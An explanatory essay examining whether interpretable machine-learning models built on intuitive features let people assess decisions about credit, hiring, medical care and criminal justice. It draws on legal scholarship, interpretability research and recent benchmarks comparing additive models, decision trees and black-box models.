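# Whether interpretable models built on intuitive features allow machine-learning decisions to be assessed

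## The claim, its terms and its premises

Banks, employers and hospitals use machine learning to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a hospital bed. In machine learning, a computer program derives decision rules from records of past cases, whereas older systems relied on people to write them. The derived rules often predict well, but because nobody wrote them, perhaps nobody can say what they are or whether they are any good.

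Many legal scholars and regulators, and some computer scientists, demand that people be able to understand a machine-learning model and that each piece of information it uses have an intuitive link to what it predicts. They believe people cannot otherwise assess the model's decisions. Selbst and Barocas (2018) described and criticised this demand in a law review article, *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*. They argued that intuitiveness is one means of reaching sound decisions, and that people who treat it as the goal may overlook other means that work better. They did not object to wanting models that make sense.

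### Models, features and outcomes

A model here is a rule or set of rules that turns information about a case into a prediction. Its features are the pieces of information it takes in, such as an applicant's income or the number of payments she has missed. The outcome is what it predicts, such as default on a loan or death from pneumonia. The lender or hospital then acts on the prediction, often by comparing it with a threshold. The basis of a decision is the features and relationships the model used to produce its output in that case.

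To train a model, a developer gathers records of past cases whose outcomes are known. A program searches these records (the training data) for relationships between features and outcomes, and builds a model that reproduces the recorded outcomes as closely as it can. The developer then applies the model to new cases.

Human judgment enters at several points, including the choice of outcome. Kim (2017), in *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work*, drew on earlier work by Barocas and Selbst to show how much depends on that choice. A credit card charge is either fraudulent or not, but "good employee" has no such plain meaning. A developer has to replace it with something measurable, such as higher sales, shorter production time or a longer stay in the job, and each choice gives a different model.

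People mostly do not choose which relationships the program finds. Kim, a law professor, contrasted data mining with ordinary social science. A researcher who suspects that military service makes people better managers picks her data and variables to test that idea, and has to use the theory to justify her choices. Data mining starts without a theory and keeps whatever correlations it finds. One study of Facebook users found a correlation between "liking" curly fries and high intelligence. An employer's model could favour applicants for liking curly fries without anyone being able to explain why that correlates with intelligence.

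### Four complaints about automated decisions

People who object to automated decisions often call them opaque, or call the model a black box, but they may mean quite different things. Selbst and Barocas, adapting Jenna Burrell's classification, distinguished four complaints.

Secrecy is the most familiar obstacle to assessing these decisions. People may not know that a scoring system exists, which is common where companies score consumers on behalf of other businesses. Or they may know it exists but be unable to find out how it works, because the firm guards it as a trade secret or fears that applicants will game it. Both problems can arise without a computer, for example when a bank makes decisions using a paper rulebook that it keeps from its customers.

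A second complaint is that disclosure helps only people trained to use it. For example, most customers learn nothing when a firm publishes its source code. This problem is also old, and the obvious way to address it is to bring in someone with the training.

Inscrutability is harder to fix. A model is inscrutable when its rules are so numerous, complex or interdependent that a person cannot follow them, even with full access and the right expertise. Selbst and Barocas's minimum test of understanding was whether a person can work through the model in her head, from a given set of inputs to the output. If she cannot, the model is inscrutable. An interpretable model passes this test because its own form lets a person follow how inputs become outputs, without a second model to explain it.

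The remaining complaint, nonintuitiveness, concerns models that people can follow. A relationship is nonintuitive when someone can state it plainly but nobody can find a sensible reason for it. Selbst and Barocas distinguish such relationships from counterintuitive ones, which contradict what people expected, and unintuitive ones, which surprise people but become clear once explained. People have no intuition for or against a nonintuitive relationship.

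They argued that critics had conflated inscrutability and nonintuitiveness, which call for different remedies. The remedy for inscrutability is a usable description of the rules. Even a clear description does not remedy nonintuitiveness, because people still do not know why the rules are as they are.

### A scorecard that anyone can follow

Credit scoring illustrates the difference, because lenders have long used systems that assign points to facts about an applicant and add them up. For example, a lender might add 2 risk points for each missed payment, 3 for debts above 40% of income, and 2 for an application sent between midnight and 6 a.m. The lender would refuse anyone who scores 5 or more.

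| Missed payments | Debts above 40% of income | Score by day | Score at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | 0, accept | 2, accept |
| 0 | yes | 3, accept | 5, refuse |
| 1 | no | 2, accept | 4, accept |
| 1 | yes | 5, refuse | 7, refuse |
| 2 | no | 4, accept | 6, refuse |
| 2 | yes | 7, refuse | 9, refuse |

Applicants with three or more missed payments score at least 6 and are refused at any hour. The time of day changes the decision only for applicants with high debts and no missed payments, and for those with two missed payments and modest debts. An applicant in the first group, for example, would be approved at noon but refused at one in the morning.

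If the lender prints this card on its website, the first three complaints no longer apply, because the card is public and nobody needs training to add three small numbers. The line about the hour still bothers people, and rightly, because it is unclear why the hour should matter. Somebody who applies at 2 a.m. may be lying awake over unpaid bills, or may be a nurse with a steady wage who has just finished a late shift. These guesses suggest opposite conclusions about risk, and nothing on the card helps readers choose between them. The other two lines make more sense, since most people would expect someone who has missed payments, or who already owes a great deal, to be a worse risk. Those two lines use intuitive features, which have a plain meaning and a link to the outcome that people find sensible from what they already know.

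Real lenders have used stranger scorecards than this one. Selbst and Barocas quoted a system that the legal scholar Winnie Taylor described in 1980, in which points counted in the applicant's favour. Applicants who had lived at their address for less than six months got 39 points, those who had been there for between six months and a year and five months got 30, and those who had been there for between a year and a half and three years and five months got 27. An applicant had to stay seven and a half years to get back to 39. Each of these rules is easy to read, but it is hard to think of a reason for the dip in the middle.

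The hour of the day also has a real counterpart. Berg, Burg and colleagues (2018), in *On the Rise of FinTechs*, studied about 270,000 purchases from a German online furniture shop that shipped goods first and collected payment later. They tried to predict who would fail to pay from ten facts that customers reveal simply by using the site, including the type of device, the email provider, a typing error in the email address and the time of day of the purchase. The shop itself used such data, together with a credit bureau's score, to screen out customers with a predicted default rate above 10%.

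### Valid and justified

An assessor can ask two separate questions about the midnight line. The first is whether the relationship is valid, meaning that it holds in the cases where the lender will use the model and not only in the training data. The second is whether the lender is justified in using it, meaning that it may properly count, legally and morally, in a decision about a loan. A relationship is sound if it is valid and the lender is justified in using it. Selbst and Barocas had both questions in mind when they traced the demand for intuitive relationships to a wish to know whether the basis of a decision is sound.

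Validity can fail even where the old records are accurate. Perhaps the night-time applicants in the lender's files came mostly through one advertisement that attracted people in financial trouble. Once the advertisement stops running, the pattern disappears, but the lender still counts 2 points against people who apply at night. It may not notice the mistake for a long time. Kim pointed out that an employer who turns away a good applicant never sees her work, and so gets no evidence that would correct the model. A lender who refuses a good borrower is in much the same position. Validity also depends on what the model is used for. Caruana (2022), a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, said in a talk that a pneumonia model was good for health insurers but needed repair before anyone used it to decide on treatment.

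The German shop's data did rather well by this standard. Berg and colleagues measured how often a score correctly ranked a randomly chosen customer who paid against one who did not. Guessing would give 50%. The credit bureau's score got 68.3%, the ten digital traces alone got 69.6%, and the two together got 73.6%. On purchases not used to fit the model, the traces still reached 68.3%. These figures are for all ten traces together, so they don't show how well the hour predicts on its own. Berg and colleagues also warned that customers might change their habits once lenders began to score them, so a relationship that was valid in 2016 could stop being valid.

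None of this settles whether a shop may properly hold a typing error against a customer. Berg and colleagues expected regulators to watch whether such traces act as proxies for characteristics that the law forbids lenders to use. A proxy is a feature that stands in for another characteristic, such as race, because the two are correlated. Kim gave an example from hiring in which a feature's accuracy does not determine whether an employer may use it. One company found that the distance between home and workplace strongly predicts how long an employee will stay. The link may well be valid, and the burden of a long commute would explain it. But discrimination has shaped who lives where in many American cities, so an employer who hired by distance would probably exclude applicants along racial lines.

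### The argument in five premises

People want explanations of automated decisions for several purposes. Selbst and Barocas found three in the literature: respect for the person whom the decision affects, practical help in getting a different result next time, and a way of judging whether the decision had a proper basis. The demand for intuitive features belongs to the last of these, and so, according to Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, does most research on explaining machine-learning systems. Selbst and Barocas described the reasoning behind the demand over several passages. Step by step, it comes to this:

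1. To assess a decision, people must know the rules that produced it.
2. Knowing the rules is not enough, because people must also know why the rules hold.
3. Intuitive features supply that reason.
4. Intuition sorts sound relationships from unsound ones well enough.
5. No other method does this as well.

If all five are true, people can properly assess a machine-learning decision only where the model is interpretable and its features are intuitive.

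The case for interpretable models depends on the opening premise. Kim argued that if people cannot read a model, "it is not even possible to have the conversation" about whether an employer should use it. People who can read it may still disagree, but they at least know what they are disagreeing about.

Knowing a rule is not enough to assess it. Everyone knows the midnight line, but that knowledge does not help anyone judge it. Kim's own case was a finding that employees who had installed a new web browser, instead of using the one that came with the computer, stayed longer in their jobs. The rule alone does not show whether some unobserved trait explains both facts or the link is a coincidence that will not recur.

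Under premise 3, a developer who admits only features whose link to the outcome already makes sense has an explanation in advance for why a rule holds. Social scientists apply a similar standard, called face validity, when they give more credence to a measure that fits what they already understand about the subject.

A reason isn't necessarily a good reason, however, so the argument needs premise 4. If the explanations that people find sensible are often false, a model could be entirely readable and sensible and still be wrong. The premise also requires intuition to distinguish valid relationships from accidents in the data, and justified uses from unjustified ones. Someone could be good at the first and poor at the second. The commuting example is a difficult case for the premise because the link is so easy to explain that people may not ask whom it excludes.

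The word "only" in the conclusion comes largely from premise 5. The first four premises alone would show that intuitive features are a good way to make decisions assessable. They would leave open the possibility that a lender could also do this with a strange but accurate model and some other evidence in the model's favour.

### Who relies on the argument, and who disputes it

Few writers need all five premises. Kim proposed that an employer whose model puts a protected group at a disadvantage should have to prove the model "statistically valid and substantively meaningful". The first requirement takes more than a correlation, since the employer would have to show that no fault in the data or in how the model was built had biased the results. The second involves intuition, because it depends on what the model measures and how that relates to the job.

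Grimmelmann and Westreich (2016), in *Incomprehensible Discrimination*, reached a similar conclusion through a fictional court judgment. In a state of talking animals, a police department hires with a model that predicts job performance and selects almost only carnivores. The court wants the department to explain why the model predicts performance before it may rely on the model. Grimmelmann and Westreich worried that the model might be detecting only species, which a correlation with performance cannot rule out. However, their fictional court did not make a causal explanation an absolute requirement.

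Computer scientists have made the argument on grounds of safety. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Koch and colleagues (2015) built an interpretable model of pneumonia risk and reported that its form let people recognise and remove surprising patterns. The best known was that asthma appeared to lower a patient's risk of dying. The safety argument relies heavily on the premises that people must see the rules and that expert intuition can judge them, but it does not require restricting the features beforehand.

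The strict version of the claim goes further than some of its best-known supporters do, and Kim's later work makes this clearer. In *Algorithmic Governance and Nondiscrimination Rights in the Workplace*, Kim (2025) argued that broad regulatory oversight can help where individual rights over data do little. The Regulatory Review's *Governing Algorithmic Discrimination* (2026) reports another article in which Kim argues for combining anti-discrimination law with wider systems for overseeing algorithms. Someone who thought an intuitive link was the only serious test would have less reason to support either approach.

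Selbst and Barocas, the main opponents of the claim, concede that people can't use intuition to judge a model they can't follow, and that a readable model can still be strange. They also think intuition is powerful, because people have experience that a model's training data lack. But they deny that intuition can cope with relationships that seem odd but neither right nor wrong, and they think much of the value of machine learning comes from finding such relationships. They also deny that intuition is the only way to assess a model's decisions.

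The disagreement is partly about what "why" means in premise 2. Kim, like Grimmelmann and Westreich, wanted to know why a relationship exists in the world. Selbst and Barocas asked why the developers ended up with these rules, and looked for the answer in documents about how the developers built the model. For the midnight line, they would ask who decided to record the hour, what the lender was trying to predict, and which other versions of the card the lender tried and dropped.

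## What makes a model understandable, and what that costs in accuracy

The argument assumes that nobody can assess a decision without knowing the rules that produced it. People can easily know the rules of the midnight scorecard, because it has three lines. They probably can't know the rules of a model with hundreds of features and thousands of branches, even if the lender publishes every branch. So it matters what counts as knowing a model's rules, and whether models whose rules people can know predict less accurately than others.

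### Three senses of transparency

Computer scientists often call a model interpretable without saying what they mean. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found that they used the word for several properties. Three of these concern how a model works, and Lipton grouped them under transparency.

A model as a whole is simulatable if a person can take its inputs and parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. Lipton admitted that "reasonable" is subjective, but thought human capacities too limited for people to disagree about it very widely. Selbst and Barocas based their minimum test of understanding on this definition, though they also allowed for partial simulation, where someone knows how a few of the inputs affect the output but can't reproduce the rest.

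Whether a person can work through a model by hand depends as much on its size as on its type. A linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results, is manageable with five features but not with five thousand. Lipton therefore denied that linear models, rules or decision trees are interpretable by nature. A small neural network might be easier to follow than a very long list of rules.

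A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive explanation. For example, one branch of a medical model might cover all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150. A short model fails this test if its features are anonymous codes or elaborate combinations of other features. Even a plain feature can have a misleading weight. In Lipton's example of a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. Presumably the people most at risk are also the most likely to get vaccinated, so without those other features vaccination appears to increase the risk of flu.

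Algorithmic transparency is a property of the training algorithm. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training will reach a single solution, even on data not yet collected. Lipton pointed out that deep neural networks, which process inputs through many layers of calculation, had no such guarantee. But the guarantee does not help anyone understand the finished model. A linear model with five thousand features is algorithmically transparent but still inscrutable in Selbst and Barocas's sense.

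Premise 1 depends more on simulatability than on the other two, because a person who cannot work out what a model does with a case hardly knows its rules.

### Four properties that make a model easier to follow

Selbst and Barocas named four mathematical properties that affect how easily people can simulate a model: linearity, monotonicity, continuity and dimensionality. Four imaginary rules for turning an applicant's debts into risk points illustrate the first three.

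| Debts as a share of income | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear rule | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Doubling rule | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Zigzag rule | 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Rule with a jump | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The linear rule adds one point for each extra tenth of income owed, so a reader who has seen two entries can fill in the rest. The doubling rule is just as short to state, but people are bad at extrapolating it. For an applicant whose debts equal her whole income, the linear rule gives 10 points and the doubling rule gives 512.

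The doubling rule is at least monotonic, meaning the score always moves in the same direction as debts rise. A reader who has forgotten the exact figures still knows that more debt is worse. Under the zigzag rule, she cannot guess whether an applicant at 35% does better or worse than one at 30%. The old scorecard was not monotonic either, because it gave the most points to people who had just moved house or had stayed in one place for many years.

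A rule is continuous if a small change in the input never makes the output jump. The debt line in the midnight scorecard is not continuous, because an applicant at 39.9% gets no points and one at 40.1% gets three. A reader who saw only the scores below 40% would have no reason to expect the jump.

Dimensionality is the number of features. People can draw the effect of one feature as a line and the effect of two as a surface, but they cannot picture the effect of more. The number of possible cases also grows quickly, from 1,024 with ten yes-or-no features to more than a million with twenty.

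A model can lack some of these properties and still be easy to follow. The midnight scorecard jumps at 40% and again at midnight, but anyone can use it because it has only three lines, and each adds the same number of points regardless of the others. A model with many features is hardest to follow when the effect of one feature depends on the values of others. Developers of interpretable models mostly try to limit this dependence, or at least make it visible.

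### Scorecards, trees and additive models

Point-scoring systems work like the midnight scorecard, and a training program can choose the points from past records. Lipton noted that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trained its models by logistic regression and gave interpretability as a reason. Logistic regression adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. FICO's features included the number of late payments and the average age of an applicant's accounts, sorted into bands.

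Short formulas can still mislead. Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Interpretability*, gave the example of a model that estimates a child's age from height and weight, both measured on a standardised scale:

age = 2.12 × height − 0.94 × weight

In a formula that predicts children's age from their height and weight, the weight term has a minus sign even though older children are heavier. Height and weight are so closely related that the weight term mostly corrects the height term. The formula's average squared error is 0.25. The error is 1.13 with the height term alone and 4.74 with the weight term alone, which is worse than the 2.04 that comes from leaving out both. Anyone can work out this model's predictions, but a person who reads the weight term by itself will wrongly conclude that heavier children tend to be younger. Bertsimas and colleagues concluded that counting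 a model's terms is not enough to judge how understandable it is. They argued that because people take in a model one piece at a time, it is easier to understand if the early pieces already predict fairly well.

A decision tree is a branching series of questions. To build one, a program usually looks for the single question that best separates past cases by outcome, splits the cases by the answer, and repeats this within each group. A tree can reproduce the midnight scorecard exactly. Its first question would be whether the applicant has missed three or more payments, and anyone who has would be refused. The next would be whether debts exceed 40% of income. If they do, applicants with any missed payment would be refused, and the decision for the others would depend on when they applied. If they don't, the hour would matter only for applicants who have missed two payments.

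This version makes a single refusal easy to trace, since nobody answers more than four or five questions. But the hour now appears on two branches, and a reader has to find both to see what difference it makes overall. This problem gets much worse in large trees because, as Lipton observed, the size of a tree can grow far faster than the length of any path through it. An applicant could follow her own refusal through a full tree ten questions deep in ten steps, but the tree would have 1,024 endpoints, too many for anyone to take in the lender's whole policy.

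A rule list is a one-sided decision tree. The reader goes down a series of "if" statements and uses the prediction attached to the first one that fits the case. Each rule applies only to people who matched none of the earlier rules, so the tenth rule is hard to interpret without reading the first nine.

Additive models keep the simple arithmetic of a scorecard but allow each feature a more flexible effect. The formula is

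f(x) = f1(x1) + f2(x2) + f3(x3) + ...

where x1 is the value of one feature, such as age, and f1 is a curve that gives the contribution of each possible age. Usually there is also a constant, and for a yes-or-no outcome a fixed function converts the total into a probability. A scorecard is an additive model whose curves are all flat steps, and a linear model is one whose curves are all straight lines. In a widely used modern version, the Explainable Boosting Machine or EBM, a program builds the curves out of many small decision trees. The reader sees one graph for each feature, reads off a contribution from each and adds them up. Twenty features need only twenty graphs, because no curve depends on any feature but its own.

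The effect of one feature often depends on another. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) gives an example from a standard dataset of hourly bicycle rentals. On working days, rentals peak when people travel to and from work, while on other days they have a single broad peak around midday. A plain additive model has only one curve for the hour, so it averages the two patterns and gets both wrong.

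The usual remedy is to add terms for pairs of features, such as f12(x1, x2), which can let the hour have a different effect on working days than at weekends. In *BAM*, Koike (2026) found that pairwise terms cut an EBM's typical error on the bicycle data from 99.8 to 49.4 rentals, but made almost no difference on two other datasets. On the ranking measure used in the furniture-shop study, the EBM's score rose from 92.8% to 92.9% for identifying people with high incomes, and from 82.9% to 83.1% for identifying people with diabetes.

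Pairwise terms make the model harder to read, because the reader needs a surface or a coloured map for every pair. In the bicycle model, the hour appears in one curve and seven surfaces, so 8 a.m. has no single contribution to read off. Moving from 8 to 10 a.m. on a working day lowers the prediction by about 257 to 430 rentals, depending on the other features. Koike added that the surfaces are often so irregular that experts cannot check them against their knowledge of the subject.

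Both papers propose models that are easier to read than an EBM with pairs but usually somewhat less accurate. Koike restricts each surface to a smooth hill or valley, and fifteen of these reduce the bicycle error to 66.0. *Interpretability-by-Design* describes a model type called CALM, which has several curves for a feature and a condition for when each applies. For example, 8 a.m. contributes +246 on working days and −122 on days off.

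### Whether simple form costs accuracy

If interpretable models predicted as well as any others, people could accept premise 1 without losing accuracy. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that interpretable models often do predict as well, and called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must conflict. Her claim was mainly about structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with one row per person and one column per feature. On such data, she wrote, complex models often do no better than simple ones once the features are well prepared.

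Rudin drew partly on her own experience of predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Being able to interpret the results helped the team much more, because it exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data were generated. After several rounds of corrections, the most accurate models were sparse, with few features. Benchmarks on fixed datasets don't measure this advantage, because nobody goes back to correct the data.

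Rudin's other main example was COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 inputs. She reported that a list of three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predicts rearrest as well as COMPAS does.

Cases like these led her to propose a rule that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects people's lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model has similar accuracy. Rudin and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, expected that the rule would keep black boxes out of nearly all high-stakes decisions.

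Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, argued that insisting on a simple form can reduce accuracy, because the developer then searches a smaller set of models, which may not include the best one. They therefore recommended simple forms for fairly simple relationships, and thought that complex relationships may require a black box. But they accepted that a restriction can improve predictions if it matches the world, for example when only a few features matter. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, warned that in medicine and elsewhere an interpretable model may sometimes be less accurate, and urged policymakers to face that trade-off openly.

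Lipton pointed out that linear models often match neural networks only after experts have heavily engineered the features. Such a model may still be short, but its inputs no longer have a plain meaning, so it has lost decomposability, which accuracy figures don't measure.

These positions are closer than they seem, because Rudin denied only that a trade-off is inevitable. How often one occurs and how large it is remain open questions, which recent benchmarks partly resolve.

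### What recent benchmarks found

*Interpretability-by-Design* compared additive models with XGBoost on 24 public datasets. XGBoost is a black box that adds up a long sequence of decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. A difference counted as a win only if it exceeded the variation between repeated runs. XGBoost beat the plain additive model on 5 of the 10 datasets with a yes-or-no outcome and on 12 of the 14 where the outcome was a quantity, such as the number of rentals. On a typical dataset, CALM recovered about a third of the plain additive model's shortfall.

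Many of these decisions depend on yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a borrower will default or a patient will die. The result supports Rudin about half the time for such predictions, but mostly supports her critics when the model predicts a quantity. A developer can't tell in advance which kind of dataset she has, but she can easily find out by training both models.

In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison of interpretable methods with one another. They tested sixteen method-and-task combinations on 216 real datasets, 137 with a quantity to predict and 79 with a yes-or-no outcome. For quantities, EBMs came first, closely followed by a method that searches for a short mathematical formula, and plain linear models did badly. For yes-or-no outcomes, EBMs had a slight lead, naive Bayes, an old method, lagged behind, and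 the rest were hard to tell apart. The study included no black box, so it cannot measure how much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable model. It does suggest that comparing black boxes only with linear models will exaggerate that loss when the outcome is a quantity.

Billa and colleagues also found that programs searching for the smallest good decision tree produced much more compact trees than the usual method, with roughly the same accuracy, but took about a hundred times as long to train.

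Black-box models have meanwhile become more accurate. Tabular foundation models are large neural networks trained in advance on a great many tables, and they can predict the missing outcomes in a new table without any training for that task. *TabTune* (2025) reports that they are typically 2 to 4 percentage points more accurate than boosted trees such as XGBoost, with averages of about 85 to 88% against 83 to 86%. In a thousand loan decisions, that would mean 20 to 40 fewer mistakes. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) found a similar gap on 49 datasets, where TabPFN, the best-known of these models, averaged 0.854 and XGBoost 0.828.

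The advantage extends to lending. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), a recent version, TabPFN-3, beat CatBoost, the strongest of the conventional models, on 13 of 14 datasets for predicting which borrowers would default and on 6 of 7 for predicting how much the lender would lose on a default.

Boosted trees are black boxes too, so none of these margins measures the accuracy lost by choosing an interpretable model, but they do raise the accuracy such a model has to match. When Rudin wrote, an additive model that matched boosted trees was about as accurate as anything available for tabular data. A developer who uses that additive model today may be giving up another two or three points, although the benchmarks use different datasets, so their gaps can't simply be added. A black box would also satisfy Rudin's proposed rule more easily now, depending on how close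 "similar accuracy" has to be.

The new models are also harder to understand than the ones they replace. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) reports that researchers still know very little about how TabPFN arrives at its predictions. The study found recognisable intermediate steps inside the network, but a lender would need much more than that to trace how a refusal was reached.

### Readable rules for some people

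Some developers try to avoid choosing between the two kinds of model. A hybrid model has a set of readable rules for the cases they handle well and passes all other cases to a black box. Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, reproduced one that predicts reoffending. It works like this:

1. If the defendant has no prior crimes and is 30 or older, predict no reoffending.
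2. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than five prior crimes and is between 24 and 30, predict reoffending.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has one to three prior crimes and is 30 or older, predict no reoffending.
4. Otherwise, use a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees.

A 40-year-old defendant with a clean record can read the rule that applied to her. Every readable rule requires an age of at least 24, so a 22-year-old cannot read the rule that applied to him, whatever his record. Defendants with four or five prior crimes cannot read theirs either.

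Jabbar Zare and colleagues measured the share of each group that the readable rules cover, then took the difference between the best-covered and worst-covered groups. If the rules cover 80% of older defendants and 30% of younger ones, for example, the gap is 50 points. They tried four ways of building hybrid models on data about reoffending, income and employment, and compared groups by age, gender and race. To see how much the results depended on chance, they retrained each version on 1,000 random resamples of the data and kept the models with nearly the best accuracy.

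In almost every setting, the share of people covered by the readable rules differed greatly between groups. In several, the gap was close to 100 percentage points, with the rules covering nearly everyone in one group and nearly nobody in another. In one set of models trained on the reoffending data, African-American defendants generally got a readable rule less often than other defendants. The gaps were widest where the rules and the black box each handled a substantial share of the cases.

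Whether a person got a rule or the black box also depended partly on luck, since two models with almost the same accuracy often differed in which one they gave the same person. The researchers could narrow the gaps between groups by setting the training program to reject any set of rules with a gap above 5 points. This barely affected accuracy and added few rules, but it did not make the treatment of individuals less arbitrary.

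If people must know the rules to assess a decision, a hybrid model allows only some people's decisions to be assessed. The average share of cases the rules cover would not show this. The finding about accuracy is more encouraging, because it means a developer can often spread the readable rules more evenly without making predictions worse.

### An objection to the word itself

Some critics doubt that the demand for interpretable models is clear enough to act on. In the philosophy paper *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) argued that "interpretable" and similar words have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so they are of little use in solving the problems that led people to ask for interpretability. Lipton had made a related complaint, but he thought authors could fix the problem by choosing a definition and showing that their model meets it. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in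 *Philosophy of science at sea*, were also more hopeful than Krishnan, because computer scientists define interpretability in terms of understanding and explanation, which philosophers of science have long studied.

The objection is serious for any law that simply requires interpretable models. One lender could comply with a linear model of five thousand features because its training is well understood, and another with a decision tree with a thousand endpoints because each path is short. Neither model would let a regulator see the lender's whole policy. The objection has much less force against a specific claim, such as that a clerk can work out any applicant's score from three facts in under a minute. Anyone can check that claim by timing clerks, and researchers have run roughly similar experiments.

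Premise 1 therefore has to specify who needs to know the rules and what they want to find out. An applicant who wonders why the lender refused her needs to see only one path through a decision tree. A regulator who wants to know whether the hour of application ever matters needs to see every path, or needs a model in which the hour has a single line or curve.

For some purposes, people need to see the model's rules. Rudin noted that COMPAS does not consider the seriousness of the current crime, and that judges are supposed to account for this themselves but many may not know it. A judge who could read the model would see the omission. Rudin also worried about typing errors. If clerks enter 130 items per defendant and get 1% of them wrong, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error in their record. With only two items, age and number of past crimes, the figure is 2%, and defendants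 can check both items themselves.

The premise as stated is too broad because it covers every kind of assessment. The researchers who studied the German furniture shop checked their scores against purchases they had not used to fit the model. That test bears directly on whether the model's relationships are valid, and people can run it without reading the model. They do need to know the model's rules to find out which facts a decision took into account and how much each one counted. For many yes-or-no predictions, they can have that knowledge with little or no loss of accuracy compared with boosted trees, though often with some loss compared with the newest black boxes.

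A person who can work through a model's arithmetic may still not understand its inputs, because a developer could build a simple scorecard from features that nobody can make sense of.

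## What makes a feature intuitive

Social workers used a model that scored reports of possible child abuse from 1 to 20 to help them decide which to investigate. The model was linear and had more than 400 features, designed by hand and labelled in ordinary English. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) reports on a year of work with these social workers, which found that most of the confusion and distrust came from the features rather than from the type of model or explanation.

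Some features were confusing because of their wording, such as "role of child is sibling is FALSE". Screeners also couldn't see what food aid to the family had to do with abuse. One expert noticed that the model lowered a child's predicted risk when both parents' dates of birth were missing, and could not imagine how missing dates would protect a child.

### Meaning, relevance and direction

People who ask for intuitive features may want any of three things. They may want each feature to have a plain meaning, so that they know which fact about the case it records. They may want to see why that fact would be relevant to the outcome. Or they may want the feature's effect to make sense, including whether more of it raises or lowers the risk, how steeply, and whether the effect ever reverses.

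A developer can settle meaning and relevance before training by choosing which features to allow, but direction and shape depend on what the training program does with those features. This is a problem for premise 3, that intuitive features supply the reason a rule holds. If a developer allows only features with an obvious connection to default, people can see why those features should count, but they may still not see why they should count in the way they do.

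The residence points that Taylor (1980) described in *Meeting the Equal Credit Opportunity Act's Specificity Requirement* fail in this way. Time at an address is easy to understand, and so is a lender's interest in it, since people who stay put are easier to find and probably have steadier lives. But applicants lost points after six months at an address and again after a year and a half, and took years to regain them.

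An applicant who relied on common sense would have done badly under these rules. American lenders must give people the main reasons for a refusal, and "length of residence" is one of the standard reasons on the official sample form. Someone refused for that reason after a year at her address would probably stay there and apply again later. Waiting six months would have lost her another three points, whereas moving would have gained her nine.

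With some effort, people can think of an explanation for part of this. Perhaps a landlord or mortgage lender has recently checked the finances of anyone who has just moved in, which might explain why newcomers do well, but not why the advantage takes so long to return.

The drop after six months is counterintuitive because most people expect a longer stay to help. The finding about missing birth dates also contradicts what people expect, and in both cases the contradiction is a reason to investigate. When a relationship is nonintuitive, people have no expectation for it to contradict. Selbst and Barocas quoted a prediction by the legal scholar Paul Ohm that marketers will decide which shoes to advertise to people based on the fruit they eat at breakfast. Hardly anyone has an expectation about whether grapefruit eaters want boots, so an assessor who reads such a rule has no grounds to suspect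 or trust it.

Social scientists' counterpart to the demand for intuitive features is face validity. A questionnaire about anxiety has face validity if its questions concern sleepless nights, but not if they concern favourite colours, even if the colours turn out to predict anxiety better. Face validity is a reason to take a measure seriously before the results come in, but researchers still have to test the measure. The judgment also depends on who makes it, since a social worker and a statistician start from different knowledge.

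### Forcing an effect to run one way

Lenders can rule out a reversal like the one in the residence points by training the model under a monotonicity constraint. Such a constraint can ensure, for example, that more missed payments never lower the predicted risk if everything else about the applicant stays the same. For boosted trees, the training program enforces the constraint by rejecting splits that would break it and by limiting the values at the ends of the branches.

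Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, measured how much these constraints reduce accuracy on five public datasets, using three widely used programs for building boosted trees. Koklev based the directions on economic reasoning and earlier research, checked them against the training data, and left a feature unconstrained where the evidence was mixed. The table gives the average losses across the three programs. Ranking is the measure from the furniture-shop study, and the error in probabilities is the average squared gap between the predicted probability of default and the actual outcome.

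| Dataset | Features constrained | Loss in ranking | Rise in error of probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club, online loans | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit, consumer borrowing | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| German consumer credit | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Polish company bankruptcies | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% |

For consumer lending, then, the constraints reduce performance very little. This is some evidence that lenders' expectations about direction agree with the data, but the evidence is limited because Koklev constrained only the features whose direction was already fairly clear. In the Polish data, where most of the features were constrained, the ranking of companies got only a little worse, but the predicted probabilities got much worse. Koklev suspected that some constraints conflicted with the real relationships.

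A monotonicity constraint fixes the direction of an effect but not its shape, so the predicted risk can still jump when debts pass 40% of income. The constraint also doesn't ensure that the feature is relevant or that the chosen direction is right. A developer could require that risk rise with shoe size, or fall as debts grow, and the training program would enforce either constraint. Features without a natural order, such as occupation, can't be constrained this way. Even with constraints, the model may consist of hundreds of trees that nobody can follow.

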